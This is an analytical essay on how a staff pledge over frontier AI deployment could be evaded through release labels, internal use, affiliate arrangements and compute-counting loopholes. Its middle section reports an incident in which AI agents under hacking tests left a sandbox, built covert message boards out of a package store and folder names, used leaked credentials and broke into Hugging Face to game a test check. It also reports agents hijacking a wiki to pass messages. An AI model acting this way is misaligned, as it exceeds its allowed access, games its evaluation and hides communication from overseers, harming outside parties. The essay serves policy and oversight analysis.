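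Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It instead gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations got access. On Amazon's cloud, only organisations on an approved list could use the model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

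Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic argued that defenders needed a head start because attackers could use the same model to break in. Mowshowitz agreed in *Claude Mythos*, writing that selling it to anyone with a credit card would have caused "chaos". By early June the original 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations. Anthropic said it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It expected many rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months.

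EU guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests staged access and vetted users, according to GGI, an alliance of professional firms. If a pledge treated every limited release as an attempt to evade the red line, companies would be penalized for following that guidance.

Mythos Preview is also a poor example of a company using a limited release to avoid scrutiny. Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages on the day of the announcement, the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling generally. By limiting the release, it also gave up most of the model's potential customers, a much more expensive step than labeling a public release "experimental". Anthropic says in the card that its safety framework did not require it to hold the model back.

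Still, the partners were using the model. If a company gave partners similar access to a model above 10^27 FLOP and published no independent assessment, signers would have to decide whether that was deployment. It almost certainly would be under California's definition, since the partners were scanning their own code and not mainly evaluating the model, but it would not be under the parliamentarians' definition. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) slightly supports the broader reading because it qualifies the word, describing the model as "widely deployed within Anthropic" and as not deployed "for general access".

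The EU's definition depends on where the partners are, which has little to do with what worried the signers. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, from the law firm CMS, questions whether the AI Act applied to the model at all and says Anthropic could probably use a research exemption if it needed one. In June, Anthropic was preparing to let the EU's cybersecurity agency join the programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). If a staff pledge used the EU's wording, adding a single partner in Europe could therefore determine whether the pledge applied.

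Later releases blurred the boundary further. On 9 June Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to everyone and kept Claude Mythos 5 for a small group, although both are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable has extra safeguards, which pass some queries to a weaker model. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November. A company might therefore publish an assessment of the guarded version and supply partners with the more dangerous unguarded one. Anthropic has not done this, since its system card for version 5.2 covers both, but the invented pledge does not specify which version the assessors must examine.

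People without access to a restricted model can still benefit from it through other products. Anthropic limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, but the model's capabilities also powered Claude Security, a product for finding software flaws that was open to all Enterprise customers. A definition of "deployment" that counted only people with direct access would miss those customers.

### Counting the people outside

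Signers could close most of these gaps by counting users and ignoring labels. They might add this to the pledge:

> The company deploys a model when more than 200 people outside the company can use any version of it, directly or through a product, whatever the company calls the release and whether or not anyone pays.

The limit is arbitrary, but it should be a number of people, because one partner organisation might have thousands of engineers. Under this wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have counted as deployed on 25 March. The roughly 50 organisations that first received Mythos Preview would have passed the limit with five users each.

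A company could still run a programme like Glasswing, as long as it published an independent assessment first. The assessment would take time, and if the model is finding thousands of serious flaws, each week of waiting leaves software open to attack. Anthropic had its own assessment ready when it announced the programme, about six weeks after staff began using an early version of the model, but an independent one might take longer.

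Outside testing would suffer more directly, because testers are people outside the company too. An assessment might involve 30 people at a testing firm, 40 at a government institute, and 150 volunteers in a trial of whether the model helps novices with dangerous biology. With 220 people involved, arranging the assessment that the pledge demands would trigger the strike. The company could get back under the limit by dropping 20 volunteers, or it could cancel the trial and lose perhaps the best evidence about novices. The pledge would therefore give management a reason to reduce the outside scrutiny that signers wanted to increase.

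An exemption for testers would fix this, but it would bring back California's problem with "primary purpose", because a company could call its partners testers. The signers could limit the exemption to people who only test the model and are free to publish what they find. Glasswing's partners would not qualify, because they use the model to secure their own software. But the limit would also exclude some testers the signers would surely want, such as government specialists who cannot publish what they learn about weapons.

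A separate limit of perhaps 1,000 testers looks like the better compromise. A company could abuse it by calling 1,000 customers testers, but it could not offer an unassessed model to a million people as an experiment.

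## Whether the line covers use inside the company

A clause that counts only people outside the company doesn't limit how the company's own staff use a model. Under the 200-person wording, a lab could train a model far above 10^27 FLOP, use it internally for anything from drafting contracts to designing its successor, and never trigger the pledge. Researchers call this internal deployment, meaning the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. It is often an early stage of a release. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. A company can also choose never to release a model.

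### What a model can do before anyone releases it

Kwon and Casper describe how internal use differs from selling a model to customers. Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but staff often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, because these are more useful for research. Internal systems also have wider permissions than a customer's chatbot, which cannot run code on the company's servers. An internal research system might be able to read the company's code, change some of it, launch training runs and use other AI systems.

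The company can also use the model to build the next one. By late 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was saying that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

How much this matters for a pledge depends on what the signers fear. If they worry about strangers using a model to make weapons, outside release is a sensible trigger, because strangers cannot use the model before then. If they worry that a model will escape human control, or that models will improve their successors faster than anyone can check the results, much of the danger could come before release, because internal systems have the access to computers and code that a model would need for either. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July were worried about automated AI research, which a lab can carry out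 without any customers. If they made a pledge that counted only outside users, it would not cover that research, and the company could avoid triggering it without any deliberate plan, simply by using its best model internally, where it is most valuable.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave a detailed account in a technical report and a shorter one in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

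OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which use software tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access. But they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted and that could reach the internet.

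The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found these notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May agents had found a way to make Artifactory fetch material from the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this at the time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not learn of its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' traffic took Artifactory down on 4 July, and OpenAI discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July.

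A day later the agents had found another way out and rebuilt the message board, this time by writing messages in folder names. Some looked for ExploitGym solutions on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the rest. Over the next three days agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they had read online that the test also checked how a model found its answer. They kept going to pass that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

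Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI worked out that its models had caused the break-in only after a 19 July alert about odd activity in its own network, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a version with more safeguards. The other was an internal research model of similar scale, trained for persistence and for working with other agents. It had what OpenAI calls the "broadest confirmed role" and was responsible for the main chain of break-ins. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it. OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model" in the first announcement, then explained a week later that it was an internal-only prototype. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose either description to escape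 a rule. Still, a pledge about "pre-release models" would have covered the model as first described, but might not have covered it as an internal-only prototype.

OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, but Hugging Face lost private data and credentials, and agents also got into a few accounts on other services. So a model with no outside users did serious harm to outsiders, and under a pledge based on the number of outside users, the count would have been zero. Similarly, Anthropic said that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests, and Google said that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

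The incident gives less support for a pledge that covers internal deployment in the strict sense, because the models were taking a test, not doing the company's work. OpenAI says it was already monitoring a "significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents, while the hacking tests had no such monitoring. A pledge could therefore cover all everyday work inside the company without covering the model that broke into Hugging Face.

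### Three gaps in the laws

If signers copy wording from the new AI laws, their pledge could inherit all three gaps that Kwon and Casper found in how those laws deal with internal use. Kwon and Casper reviewed the laws as they stood in January 2026.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both tie their public safety reports to the release of a model to third parties, which leaves a gap in their coverage of internal use. Both laws do require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also review their assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to hours of use, the number of staff using the model, or how far the company relies on the results. The RAISE Act applies only to models that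 a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

The laws also rely on assessments made at fixed times, while an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change looked large enough to report. Both states require quarterly summaries of internal risks, but each developer sets its own test for when a modified model needs new disclosures. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for reassessment when capabilities change materially, but the company again decides when that has happened. The invented pledge has a worse version of this problem, because it requires "a published independent safety assessment" without limiting the assessment's age, so one from January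 would still satisfy it in December.

The third gap is information. When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. A model used only inside the company produces no such public record. California and New York receive confidential summaries of the internal risks but not the test data behind them. New York, unlike California, makes large developers register, but registration identifies the developers, not the models they run. New York also requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. California protects certain safety staff who report concerns, and New York's act has no equivalent. In the EU, a company must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. If the model is never placed on the market, the office mainly sees a high-level description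 of the company's procedures.

Even a duty to report incidents does not guarantee that outsiders learn of them quickly. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. The European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

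Employees should be more likely than regulators to know about internal use, since they work at the company. But if only a few of them use a model, most of those who signed a pledge may not know the model exists.

### Whether the EU's AI Act reaches inside

The EU's AI Act is not explicit about whether it covers internal deployment. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, treats the question as open and examines the arguments on both sides.

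Those who think the Act covers internal use start with its scope. It applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which is defined to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". It also applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, and to foreign companies if people in the EU use what their systems produce. If a Californian lab's staff in Dublin use its internal coding agent, the first two provisions could cover that use. If the agent runs only in California and the Dublin staff work with its research results, the third might.

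The main argument against coverage of internal use depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with the tools and interfaces that let it act. The Act covers systems once a company puts them into service, but it covers general-purpose models only once a company places them "on the market". Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company is using for research, development or prototyping and has not yet put on the market. This matters because the heaviest duties concerning the most capable models, such as assessing systemic risks, apply to the model rather than the system.

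Both sides can quote Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the Act. It repeats the exclusion for research and prototyping, and says the duties on models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that a model counts as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service.

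Pistillo finds this last sentence more persuasive. A model can do little useful work without tools and permissions, so a company that wants to use one internally will nearly always build it into a system first. Under the opposite reading, the Act would also, oddly, cover a weak, specialised program that a lab used in-house but exempt the lab's most powerful general one. Pistillo's reading seems right for a model that writes code for the next commercial product, because the company could hardly call the model inessential to that product. It is less clearly right for a model that only a research team uses.

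The Act also exempts AI that a company builds and uses solely for "scientific research and development". A lab might argue that automating AI research qualifies. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, borrowing a distinction from the EU's rules on chemicals. Those rules define scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and they count scaling up a production process as product-oriented research. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, but not a model that a company uses to make its next product more capable.

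A separate provision excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service or on the market. The July tests are therefore a harder case than ordinary internal use, because OpenAI can say that it was testing a prototype. The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, because the code of practice calls for companies to manage a covered model's risks over its whole life, including during development. The Commission could also question whether the research exemption should cover an experiment in which the model breaks into another company.

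### The Commission's inquiry

Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Two days later the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The EU had recently postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI systems, but the delay did not affect these powers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

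Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies. Lawyers have argued that the Act's exemption for research puts testing outside the office's authority.

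Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

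Specialists still disagree about how far the EU AI Act reaches, though a formal case might eventually settle the question. Until then, signers who wrote "deployment has the meaning given in the EU AI Act" into their pledge would have to take a side in that dispute within days, with their jobs at stake.

### Why labs say they need to use unreleased models

OpenAI has a strong case for internal testing. It says it must measure what a model can do before release to decide which safeguards the model needs, and that testing with safeguards on would understate the danger. The signers of the invented pledge want an assessment before release, which requires someone to run the model first. Safety work can also require internal use. After the July incident, OpenAI used its own models to look for weaknesses in its infrastructure, and it is using AI to test the isolation of its sandboxes.

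But the argument doesn't cover everything OpenAI was doing in July. Testers have to stop a model from refusing to see how well it can hack, but they can still monitor it. OpenAI later applied its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning to the incident, and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has since required such monitoring whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in training or tests, and whenever its stronger Astra models use tools for any work.

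### Testing a clause against ordinary work

Suppose the signers add this to their pledge:

> The company also deploys a model when more than 50 of its staff use it in any month, or when anyone uses it in training another model.

The table applies the two halves of the clause to some things a lab might do with an unreleased model above 10^27 FLOP.

| Use of the model | More than 50 staff | Used in training another model |
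|---|---|---|
| 12 people test its hacking skills with safeguards off | No | Not directly |
| 400 people draft emails and contracts with it | Yes | No |
| 70 people try to break its safeguards before release | Yes | Not directly |
| 30 researchers have it write and launch code for the next training run | No | Yes |
| 30 safety researchers have it watch the next model for cheating during training | No | Yes |

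The headcount works badly as a trigger. Under it, staff would strike over emails and a thorough safety test, but not over the hacking test or the researchers who are automating their own jobs. It would probably also have missed the July model, because only a few people used it. Counting staff made sense when each person could do only one person's work, but one researcher can now run thousands of agents.

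The other half of the clause is closer to what the signers fear, but it also covers the safety researchers in the last row. People would also argue over "not directly", because companies test models partly to learn how to train the next ones. After the incident, OpenAI began building training exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Under a strict reading of "uses it in training", a lab could trigger a strike by using what it learned from an accident to train its models.

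The signers could narrow the clause to cover only models that write training code, produce training data or grade another model's answers, with an exception for monitoring. The company might reply that the model only worked on software that all its teams share, which outsiders would find hard to disprove. The engineers who run the training would know whether this was true, so the pledge would depend on some of them having signed it.

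Kwon and Casper suggest two other kinds of trigger for regulators. The first depends on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work, or whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This kind of trigger fits the danger well, but outsiders would struggle to check it, and the "reduced safeguards" condition would cover nearly every serious hacking test. The second is mechanical, such as a cap on the total computing a company uses to run the model.

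A cap on operations could allow testing but rule out everyday use by staff. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model performs 2 × 10^12 operations for each token it produces, and the cap is 10^23 operations. A test with 900 tasks, ten attempts at each and a million tokens per attempt uses 9 × 10^9 tokens, or 1.8 × 10^22 operations. The company could run five such tests and stay under the cap. If 2,000 staff each used 20 million tokens a day, they would use 8 × 10^22 operations a day and exceed the cap on the second day.

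A model often does better when it can reason for longer. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the same test would take 1.8 × 10^24 operations, 18 times the cap. OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning drove most of the July incident, so a cap might well have caught them. But a company that shortened its tests to stay under the cap could miss abilities that a patient attacker would later find. Like the limit on outside testers, the clause would discourage the scrutiny the signers want.

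It seems better to exempt testing on conditions:

> Testing does not count as deployment while the company monitors every run and the model cannot reach outside systems. If a model gets out, the exemption ends.

This would allow a test of any length, but the July tests would have failed both conditions. The second sentence matters because OpenAI believed its sandboxes were secure, so an exemption for tests that the company "reasonably believes" to be contained would have protected it throughout. The invented pledge would still have applied only if the model's training had used more than 10^27 FLOP, and OpenAI has not said how much it used.

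The wording has its own weakness, because a company that monitors less will find fewer escapes. In July, Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Signers outside the testing team would need someone to tell them whether the company was keeping to the conditions, and since October 2026 there have been outsiders who might. Anthropic announced that month, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. If the signers were waiting for an assessor's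 report before stopping work, a delay of a few weeks could give the company all the time it needed.

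## Whether a compute line survives split or relabelled training runs

The invented pledge applies only to "a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP". A company can therefore avoid a strike by keeping its models below that figure, or by counting operations in a way that puts them below it. The count can be disputed, even though a number looks harder to argue about than a word like "deploys". Someone has to decide which operations went into training the model, and developers now build models in stages without clear boundaries.

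### What goes into the total

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and often images or sound, from an enormous collection. The result is a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer can load this file a day or a year later and continue adjusting the weights. The developer might train the model further on selected data, such as mathematics or well-written code, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to make success more likely.

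One model can also write synthetic data for another to train on. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Developers can also merge two models by averaging their weights. Where one training run ends and the next begins depends mostly on how developers record it. If engineers stop after six weeks, change the data and restart from the saved weights, they could record this as one run or two.

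The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. One is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips reach. By this method, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of peak for 174 days, perform about 6 × 10^26 operations. The other method, which works for some large language models, is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with a trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens of data also comes to 6 × 10^26. The company has all these figures, but outsiders usually have to guess at several of them.

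### Four stages, four totals

Suppose the company's next model takes 6 × 10^26 operations for pretraining, 2 × 10^26 for further training on selected data, and 3 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data for the later stages takes another 2 × 10^26. No stage crosses the pledge's line by itself, but together they total 1.3 × 10^27.

Suppose also that two-thirds of the reinforcement learning compute went to the model's attempts at tasks and a third to updating its weights.

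| What the company counts | Total | Above 10^27? |
|---|---|---|
| The largest stage, pretraining | 6 × 10^26 | No |
| Only the operations that adjust the weights | 9 × 10^26 | No |
| Pretraining and all later training | 1.1 × 10^27 | Yes |
| All training, plus the synthetic data | 1.3 × 10^27 | Yes |

The invented pledge doesn't specify which of these totals to use. Most signers would probably expect the last one. The company could reply that a model is not being trained while it is generating text, and cite the Commission's count for ordinary general-purpose models, which includes only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" (changes to the weights). But the Commission uses a broader, cumulative count to decide whether a model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk.

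Even with an agreed method, a company would have some room in the figure it reports. The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A company that reported exactly 10^27 for this model would be just inside that margin, and the reported figure would not cross a line set at "more than 10^27". A company whose own records showed 1.3 × 10^27 could not honestly call the lower figure its best judgement, but only people who had seen the records would know.

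The signers may not know how much compute a model used in total. The pretraining team might know that it used 6 × 10^26 FLOP and the reinforcement learning team that it used 3 × 10^26, while only management knows the sum. EU rules require a provider to notify the Commission when a model crosses the legal threshold, and to report the compute to two significant figures and explain how it was estimated. Signers could ask the company to publish the same information, and treat any model without a published figure as above the line. A company that keeps its compute secret for commercial reasons could instead give the figure to outside assessors, some of whom now work inside the labs.

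### What the laws add together

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, so the example model would be covered on pretraining alone. The law's counting rule is still useful for a pledge with a higher line. In AGORA's copy, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" the developer applies to an earlier model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen data. Under this wording, a company that trained a model in two stages of 6 × 10^26 operations and called each stage a separate model would still have to count both toward the total, because the second stage modifies the result of the first.

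New York now counts training compute in the same way as California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amended version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill's definition, as printed for the New York State Assembly (2026), is almost identical to California's. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an article by the law firm Cooley, points out that later training could push a model over the threshold even if pretraining did not.

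Neither state mentions synthetic data. The EU's cumulative count generally includes all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the operations for all 100. But it can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from everything else online. It can also leave out safety tests and failed experiments, an exemption worth copying so that the pledge does not discourage testing.

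The Commission also treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run, including work after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Relabelling the result "version 2" does not restart the compute count, though a new pretraining run would.

Signers could easily misapply the one-third test in the EU guidelines. Under this test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the modified version if its training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. In the example, the 3 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning exceeds 2 × 10^26, which is a third of the pretraining compute. But if the lab does this training itself, the test does not apply and the 3 × 10^26 is added to the total. If a pledge used the test to decide when a lab has made a "new model", the lab could start counting again from zero. The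 EU avoids this even for outside companies by presuming that a heavily modified version of a highly capable model is also highly capable.

The table applies the two ways of counting to some variations on the example.

| What the company does | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model as described | 1.1 × 10^27, or 1.3 × 10^27 if synthetic data counts | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Does the same but publishes the synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^27, or 1.3 × 10^27 if synthetic data counts | 1.1 × 10^27 |
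| Trains two models with 6 × 10^26 each and averages their weights | Unclear | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Trains a student with 5 × 10^26, using data that cost a 3 × 10^27 teacher 10^26 to write | 5 × 10^26, or 6 × 10^26 if synthetic data counts | 6 × 10^26 |

How the state laws treat merged models is unclear because their wording assumes one original run followed by modifications. A company could argue that training the second model was not a modification of the first. In the last row, the student model stays below the 10^27 line under every law, although it learned from a model whose training compute was three times the line.

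### Learning from a model that stays inside

The pledge also would not cover the teacher in that row if the company never deployed it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) call such a teacher an "Incognito" model in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. The developer trains the teacher above a compute threshold, keeps it off the market, and uses it to produce a student model that the developer can sell without triggering the rules.

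In one set of results that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. At that rate, a student model trained with 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP could match an ordinary model trained with 1.3 × 10^27. They put the possible saving as high as tenfold, but part of their evidence is that students can be about ten times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller student is not always as good. They acknowledge that the estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings.

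Companies also have an ordinary reason to distil, since small models are cheaper to run. Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do to get under a threshold and do not accuse any company of having done it.

New York briefly had a rule for distilled models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, so $5 million would buy roughly 5 × 10^24. The student in the table would have been far above that amount.

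The clause had gaps. It applied only if the student was smaller than the teacher and had "similar or equivalent capabilities", which a company could dispute. It covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, so a company might have avoided it by having the teacher grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The cost limit counted only the final training run, so a company could have kept that run short. Cooley reports that the March amendment removed the whole clause and made other changes that brought New York's law closer to California's. The EU guidelines likewise let developers leave the teacher's training out of the student's total.

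Signers who want to cover students could add this:

> A model whose own training took more than 10^26 FLOP also counts as above the line if the company used a model above the line to write its training data or grade its answers.

The second condition keeps a tiny model for mobile phones from triggering a strike just because it was distilled from a large one. The 10^26 threshold is based on the assumption that distillation reduces the compute needed by at most a factor of ten. If so, a distilled model just below 10^26 would be about as capable as an ordinary model just below 10^27, which the pledge already allows.

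The clause would sometimes apply when nothing worrying had happened, for example if a safety team used the lab's largest model to grade a smaller one for honesty. But the company could still release the smaller model without a strike if it published an independent assessment, so it would lose some time and money to a false alarm. Leaving the teacher model out of the clause would be worse for the signers, because the company could then train a model of any size and sell most of its abilities to the public through a smaller one.

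### Cheaper capability without relabelling

When a company counts four training stages as four models, it changes the description but not the operations or the model's abilities. An aggregation rule, a clause that adds up separate pieces of conduct, can therefore deal with it. But a company that finds a better training method needs fewer operations, so even a perfect count would put its model below the line.

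Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. A model that took 2 × 10^27 operations in January 2027 would take 10^27 a year later, and 5 × 10^26 by January 2029, when the invented pledge expires. The company could release it unassessed in 2028 without breaking the pledge or trying to get around it. This rate of progress is invented, but individual techniques can save a lot of compute. In model expansion, for example, developers build a larger model around a smaller one they have already trained. This reduced training compute by between 20% and 76% in the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected. If a model would otherwise take 1.3 × 10^27 operations, a 20% reduction would leave it just above the line at 1.04 × 10^27, and a 76% reduction would bring it down to about 3.1 × 10^26.

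Developers can also use more compute when running a model (inference compute), by having it reason for longer or write many answers and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute. Gains usually level off after that, though they continue for longer in mathematics and coding. On one mathematics benchmark, generating ten times as many answers helped about as much as using five times the training compute. By that measure, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations could perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^27. But this result came from a single coding model, and generating more answers helps only if there is some way to pick out the right one.

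Pistillo and Villalobos thought the higher cost of each answer might discourage companies from using this to avoid thresholds. That cost is a serious obstacle for a product with a hundred million users, but it matters much less if a lab wants a better assistant for thirty researchers or is testing how well a model can hack, as OpenAI was in July.

They propose converting the extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. This would be hard to use in a pledge because the conversion rate varies by task and customers can often choose how long a model reasons. The same model could cross the line for customers who pay for longer reasoning but not for those who want quick answers.

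Spreading training across several sites raises a simpler problem. If three data centres each contribute 4 × 10^26 operations to the same model, its total is 1.2 × 10^27. The chips' location matters only if the pledge refers to compute "at a single site", which it should not. But staff at one site may see only a third of the work, which is another reason to require a published total. If another company runs one of the sites, it may also be unclear whether the pledge covers that company.

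A fixed threshold can also become too low. Pistillo and Villalobos found that at the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, and no known model exceeded 10^26. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The problem is worse for a pledge, because if many unremarkable models exceed 10^27 by 2028, signers will be reluctant to strike over one of them.

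California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend updates. It has to consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. The organisers of a pledge could appoint a few signers to review its compute line in the same way, though each change would still need the other signers' consent.

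### Counting operations or testing abilities

The case for compute is strongest if it is used only to select models for closer examination. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls this use an "initial filter". A developer has to plan a large pretraining run and reserve the chips in advance, so it can estimate the compute before the model exists. The EU gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission once they know a model will cross the threshold. With similar notice, signers would have months to agree on what they would do, as would the company to arrange an assessment.

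A compute line can miss a dangerous model that is very efficient to train, and can also cover a harmless one. The European Commission gives the example of a model that only predicts weather, which would not be a general-purpose model even if its training compute were above the usual threshold for one. The invented pledge has no such exception, so its signers would have to stop work over an unassessed weather model that used more than 10^27 operations. Limiting the pledge to general-purpose models would fix this, but people could then dispute which models count as general-purpose.

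A capability test, such as the novice test Karnofsky proposed, directly measures what the signers fear, so a company could not get under the line by finding a training method that uses less compute. But testers can run it only after a model exists, and the result depends partly on how much inference compute they allow. Anthropic's complaint about its old policy would also apply, because a company testing its own models would have a reason not to find a high score.

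The EU uses both approaches. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities matching the most advanced models. The provider can dispute this but must supply the evidence, and the European Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

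The EU can use this second power to address efficient training and distillation, but doing so takes work. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document showed the Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for designating models.

Employees could imitate the EU by applying their pledge to any model above 10^27 FLOP, and to any smaller model that performs as well as one above the line. The second condition is awkward because someone would have to examine the model to discover that it was as capable as a larger one, and the pledge exists because an outsider might not have examined it. The company's own test results might show this before release, if it shared them with staff. Otherwise signers would have to wait for public benchmark scores to compare with a larger model's, and by then customers would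 already be using the model.

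## Whether the line follows work to affiliates and partners

The invented pledge applies only to what "the company" deploys. But labs share parent companies with other businesses, license models to partners and sell through contractors. In each case, the signers may work for one company while another does what they promised to strike over.

| Arrangement | Who makes the model available | Who employs the signers |
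|---|---|---|
| A sister company or subsidiary sells the model | The sister company or subsidiary | The lab |
| A cloud company offers it under its own licence | The cloud company | The lab |
| A contractor or reseller supplies it to the final customer | The contractor, though the lab may do much of the work | The lab |
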